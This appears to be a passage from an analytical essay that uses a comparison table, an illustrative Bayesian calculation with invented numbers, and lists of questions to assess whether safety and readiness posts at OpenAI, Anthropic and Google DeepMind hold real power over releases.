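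The clearest sign of freedom to publish or dissent is a holder who publicly criticises one of the company's specific decisions and still has the job a year later. Such criticism would appear in papers, personal websites or open letters. General warnings are weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that signing was fairly safe. But in August 2026 OpenAI used the word "pacing" for its own pause in training, so the petition doesn't show what happens to staff who oppose something the company wants. The letter credits Jasmine Wang, one of the three, with coining the term. If management adopted it from staff, that would be a small sign of influence.

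A company can also let its safety staff publish under a disclaimer that their views are their own, yet review every draft.

### Results

The most informative test is whether the post has changed, delayed or stopped anything. A good record of this includes the original plan, what the holder of the post found, what the company did instead, and the dates. Parts of this record may appear in system cards, incident reports and the change logs of safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI promises to publish its justification for any material change to its governance framework within 30 days.

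The link between the finding and the decision is the part most often missing. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Fortune (2026) called the August 2026 pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but did not say who had asked for the pause. Someone in a role that exists only for status could take credit for a pause like this, or for delaying a product that was not ready to sell anyway.

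A position passes the survival test if, a year after its holder leaves, somebody still does the work under any title and the results still reach the people who decide. This matters more where turnover is high, because new staff may not know why a safeguard exists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), David Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-tenured employees. A company can fake survival by filling the old title but giving the new holder different work. If it closes a team but keeps running the team's tests, more of the work has survived than the organisation chart shows.

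Outside verification has to cover claims about the readiness position as well as the model. An evaluator can confirm that a model refuses nine in ten hacking requests without learning whether anyone objected to its launch. Evaluators usually report what access they had and whether the company could veto publication.

Much of this checking is still optional. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice under its governance framework, and it arranges outside tests under its Preparedness Framework if it thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible. Government review does not make up for this. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that the American review before Astra's release was voluntary and did not amount to clearance, while the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

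TNW suggested watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. That is a good test of candour, but a company can announce a pause without revealing whether its readiness staff played any part in it.

### Seven posts side by side

"Unknown" in the table means no public evidence settles the point. The entries for closed teams describe them while they existed, except in the row on survival.

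| Test | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Superalignment | Preparedness | OpenAI's board committee | Anthropic's officer | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Advice only | None known | None known over releases | Supplied evidence; no vote | Can delay a release, with the full board | Approves jointly with the chief executive | Approval power, but unclear which council uses it |
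| Resources against promises | Unknown; lost its economists | About seven staff; promises unknown | Far less computing power than promised, according to sources | Unknown; no head for ten months | Unknown | Must ensure enough; amounts unknown | Unknown |
| Access to models and information | Unknown for models; advised executives and board | Unknown | Ran experiments on GPT-4 | Tested models before release | Briefed by executives; can demand more | Decides on full Risk Reports | Review research and projects |
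| Independent reporting line | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; a co-leader sat on the board until November 2023 | No, under research from July 2026 | Mostly, under the nonprofit's board | Doubtful; founders with other technical jobs have held it | Doubtful; senior executives lead them |
| Protection from dismissal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI reassigned the first head | Managers cannot dismiss members | Unknown | Unknown |
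| Decisions changed, delayed or stopped | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Astra slowed; team's part unknown | Unknown | Stricter safeguards in May 2025; officer's part unknown | Unknown |
| Freedom to publish or dissent | Limited by company review | Unknown | Published research; a leader criticised OpenAI on leaving | Unknown | One member has published his worries; proceedings confidential | Unknown; some colleagues dissent openly | Unknown |
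| Survival of the work | Economics continued; no direct successor as adviser | Unknown; staff dispersed | Folded into wider research | Testing continues; team's status disputed | Not yet tested | One handover so far | Unknown |
| Outside verification | None known | None known | Papers public; computing power unchecked | Of models, not of the team's influence | Promises made to two states; results unknown | METR reviewed Risk Reports, with redactions in some work | None known of their decisions |

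Counting how many tests a position passes would be misleading, because most of them measure what the holder could do. A position might pass nearly all of them without its holder ever changing a release.

Public evidence about results is thin for all seven posts. Only two have a documented change close to them, and in both cases it is unknown whether the holder asked for it. Almost as little is known about whether the holders are protected from dismissal. Companies publish long frameworks describing the work but hardly anything about the employment terms of the people who do it.

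The posts differ most in how they combine power, information and independence. Preparedness staff had good information because they ran the tests, but they had no vote. The board committee has the authority to delay a release and is more independent than the others, but it depends on executives for much of its information. Anthropic's officer has real approval power and gets detailed reports, but Anthropic has given the job to founders with a large stake in the models they judge. On the public evidence, no post has all three advantages. Little is known about how Google DeepMind's councils decide, so they could be stronger or weaker than any of the others.

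Miles Brundage's job at AGI Readiness was to advise, so the fair test is how much of his advice OpenAI took up. The team was never meant to have a veto and should not be marked down for lacking one. If an adviser makes ten recommendations in a year and the company adopts six, four of which it had already planned, the adviser changed two things. One of those two might be a delay that mattered more than everything else on the list. Nobody can apply this test to AGI Readiness because neither Brundage's list of gaps nor OpenAI's response is public, so its result is unknown rather than a failure.

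The same principle applies to the other OpenAI teams without decision rights, which should not be judged on whether they could veto a release. Superalignment's researchers should get credit if OpenAI used their methods to train or monitor later models. Mission Alignment's staff should get credit if they showed that a plan conflicted with the mission and an executive dropped it for that reason. No such case is public.

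### How far the evidence should move a reader

Bayes' rule is a way to weigh evidence of different strengths. A reader starts with the odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a position is substantive, and for simplicity the only alternative is that it is empty. The reader starts at even odds (1 to 1), or a 50% probability that the position is substantive.

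All the percentages below are invented to show the method. Each row starts again from even odds.

| Evidence over two years | Probability if substantive | Probability if empty | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the post is substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company dissolves the team | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 44% |
| A documented halt to a release, on the holder's warning | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |
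| A halt for safety reasons, with no record of who asked for it | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| No public halt of either kind | 60% | 88% | 0.68 | 41% |

On these numbers, companies close useful teams in reorganisations nearly as often as useless ones, so a dissolution changes little. It lowers the odds that the post is substantive from even to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44% (0.8/1.8). A documented halt raises the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. Four out of five substantive posts never produce a halt, but a halt is strong evidence when it happens because empty posts hardly ever produce one.

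A reader who learns of both a documented halt and a dissolution multiplies the two ratios, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. A team that has survived for two years with no public halt comes out at about 45%, so on these numbers a closed team with one documented halt looks much better. The multiplication assumes that the halt and the dissolution were unrelated. If executives closed the team because it had stopped a launch, the closure is evidence that the team had influence.

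OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to the third row. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company, and no public account connects it to any single position. The cancellation is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about any one of these positions.

Someone who suspects that companies stage halts for publicity can raise the estimated chance that an empty post would produce a documented halt. An increase from 2% to 10% would lower the ratio from 10 to 2 and the probability from 91% to 67%. A defender and a critic could then argue about that one estimate and look for evidence on it.

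Resignations can be stronger evidence than dissolutions, depending on who leaves and why. Lawfare argued in 2024 that the departures of several worried AI researchers from OpenAI were harder to dismiss as ordinary turnover because it was arguably the best place in the world for them to work. They would have been less likely to give up such good jobs if the safety work had been going well. But people also leave useful jobs to do more from outside, as Brundage may have done.

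### Signs that share a cause

Readers can easily count the same event several times. Gizmodo's list of safety departures at OpenAI had separate entries for the closure of Mission Alignment, Joshua Achiam's new title and his later resignation. If a reader treats each entry as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the combined ratio is 0.51, and the probability that the team was substantive drops from 50% to 34%.

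But once OpenAI had closed the team, its leader needed a new job title whether or not the team had been useful. If the chance of a new title was then 95% in either case, the probability of both the closure and the new title is 38% for a substantive team (40% times 95%) and 47.5% for an empty one (50% times 95%). The ratio is still 0.8, so the new title adds no evidence, and the probability that the team was substantive stays at 44%. Achiam's resignation months later might add a little evidence if it had a separate cause.

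Each further sign should therefore count only for what it adds to the earlier ones. Several of OpenAI's changes in 2026 may result from one commercial decision. TNW reported that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and that the company had shut down Sora, its video app. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left that year. A company cutting back this widely before a stock market listing might close good safety teams along with bad ones.

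Favorable evidence should be discounted in the same way. OpenAI's warning about Astra in August 2026, its pause and its extra monitoring were all responses to much the same danger, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence that a safety post was working. Ten articles based on one company statement are likewise one source.

### Questions to ask

A job applicant could ask the company:

- Which decision in the past year came out differently because of someone in this post?
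- May I speak to the last person who held it?
- How early will I see a new model, and who can refuse me access?
- Are my staff and computing power in writing, and who can cut them?
- Who can dismiss me, and what happens to my shares if I criticise the company afterwards?
- What may I publish without approval?

A journalist could ask:

- What was the original launch date, and who first asked to move it?
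- What did the safety staff recommend, and who accepted or rejected it?
- Who now does the work of the team that closed, and who is their manager?
- Do all the accounts of this event go back to the same statement or the same unnamed person?

A regulator can demand documents that the others cannot. METR (2025) lists defined responsibilities, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture as parts of responsibility for risk, and a regulator could look for evidence of each:

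- Which objections did safety staff make to releases last year, and what written answers did they get?
- How much computing power did the company approve for safety work each quarter, and how much did the teams receive?
- How many days passed between the first sign of each serious incident and the board's hearing of it?
- Has the company dismissed, moved or demoted anyone within six months of their raising a concern?
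- Which approvals take effect automatically if nobody replies?
- May inspectors interview the testers without a manager in the room?
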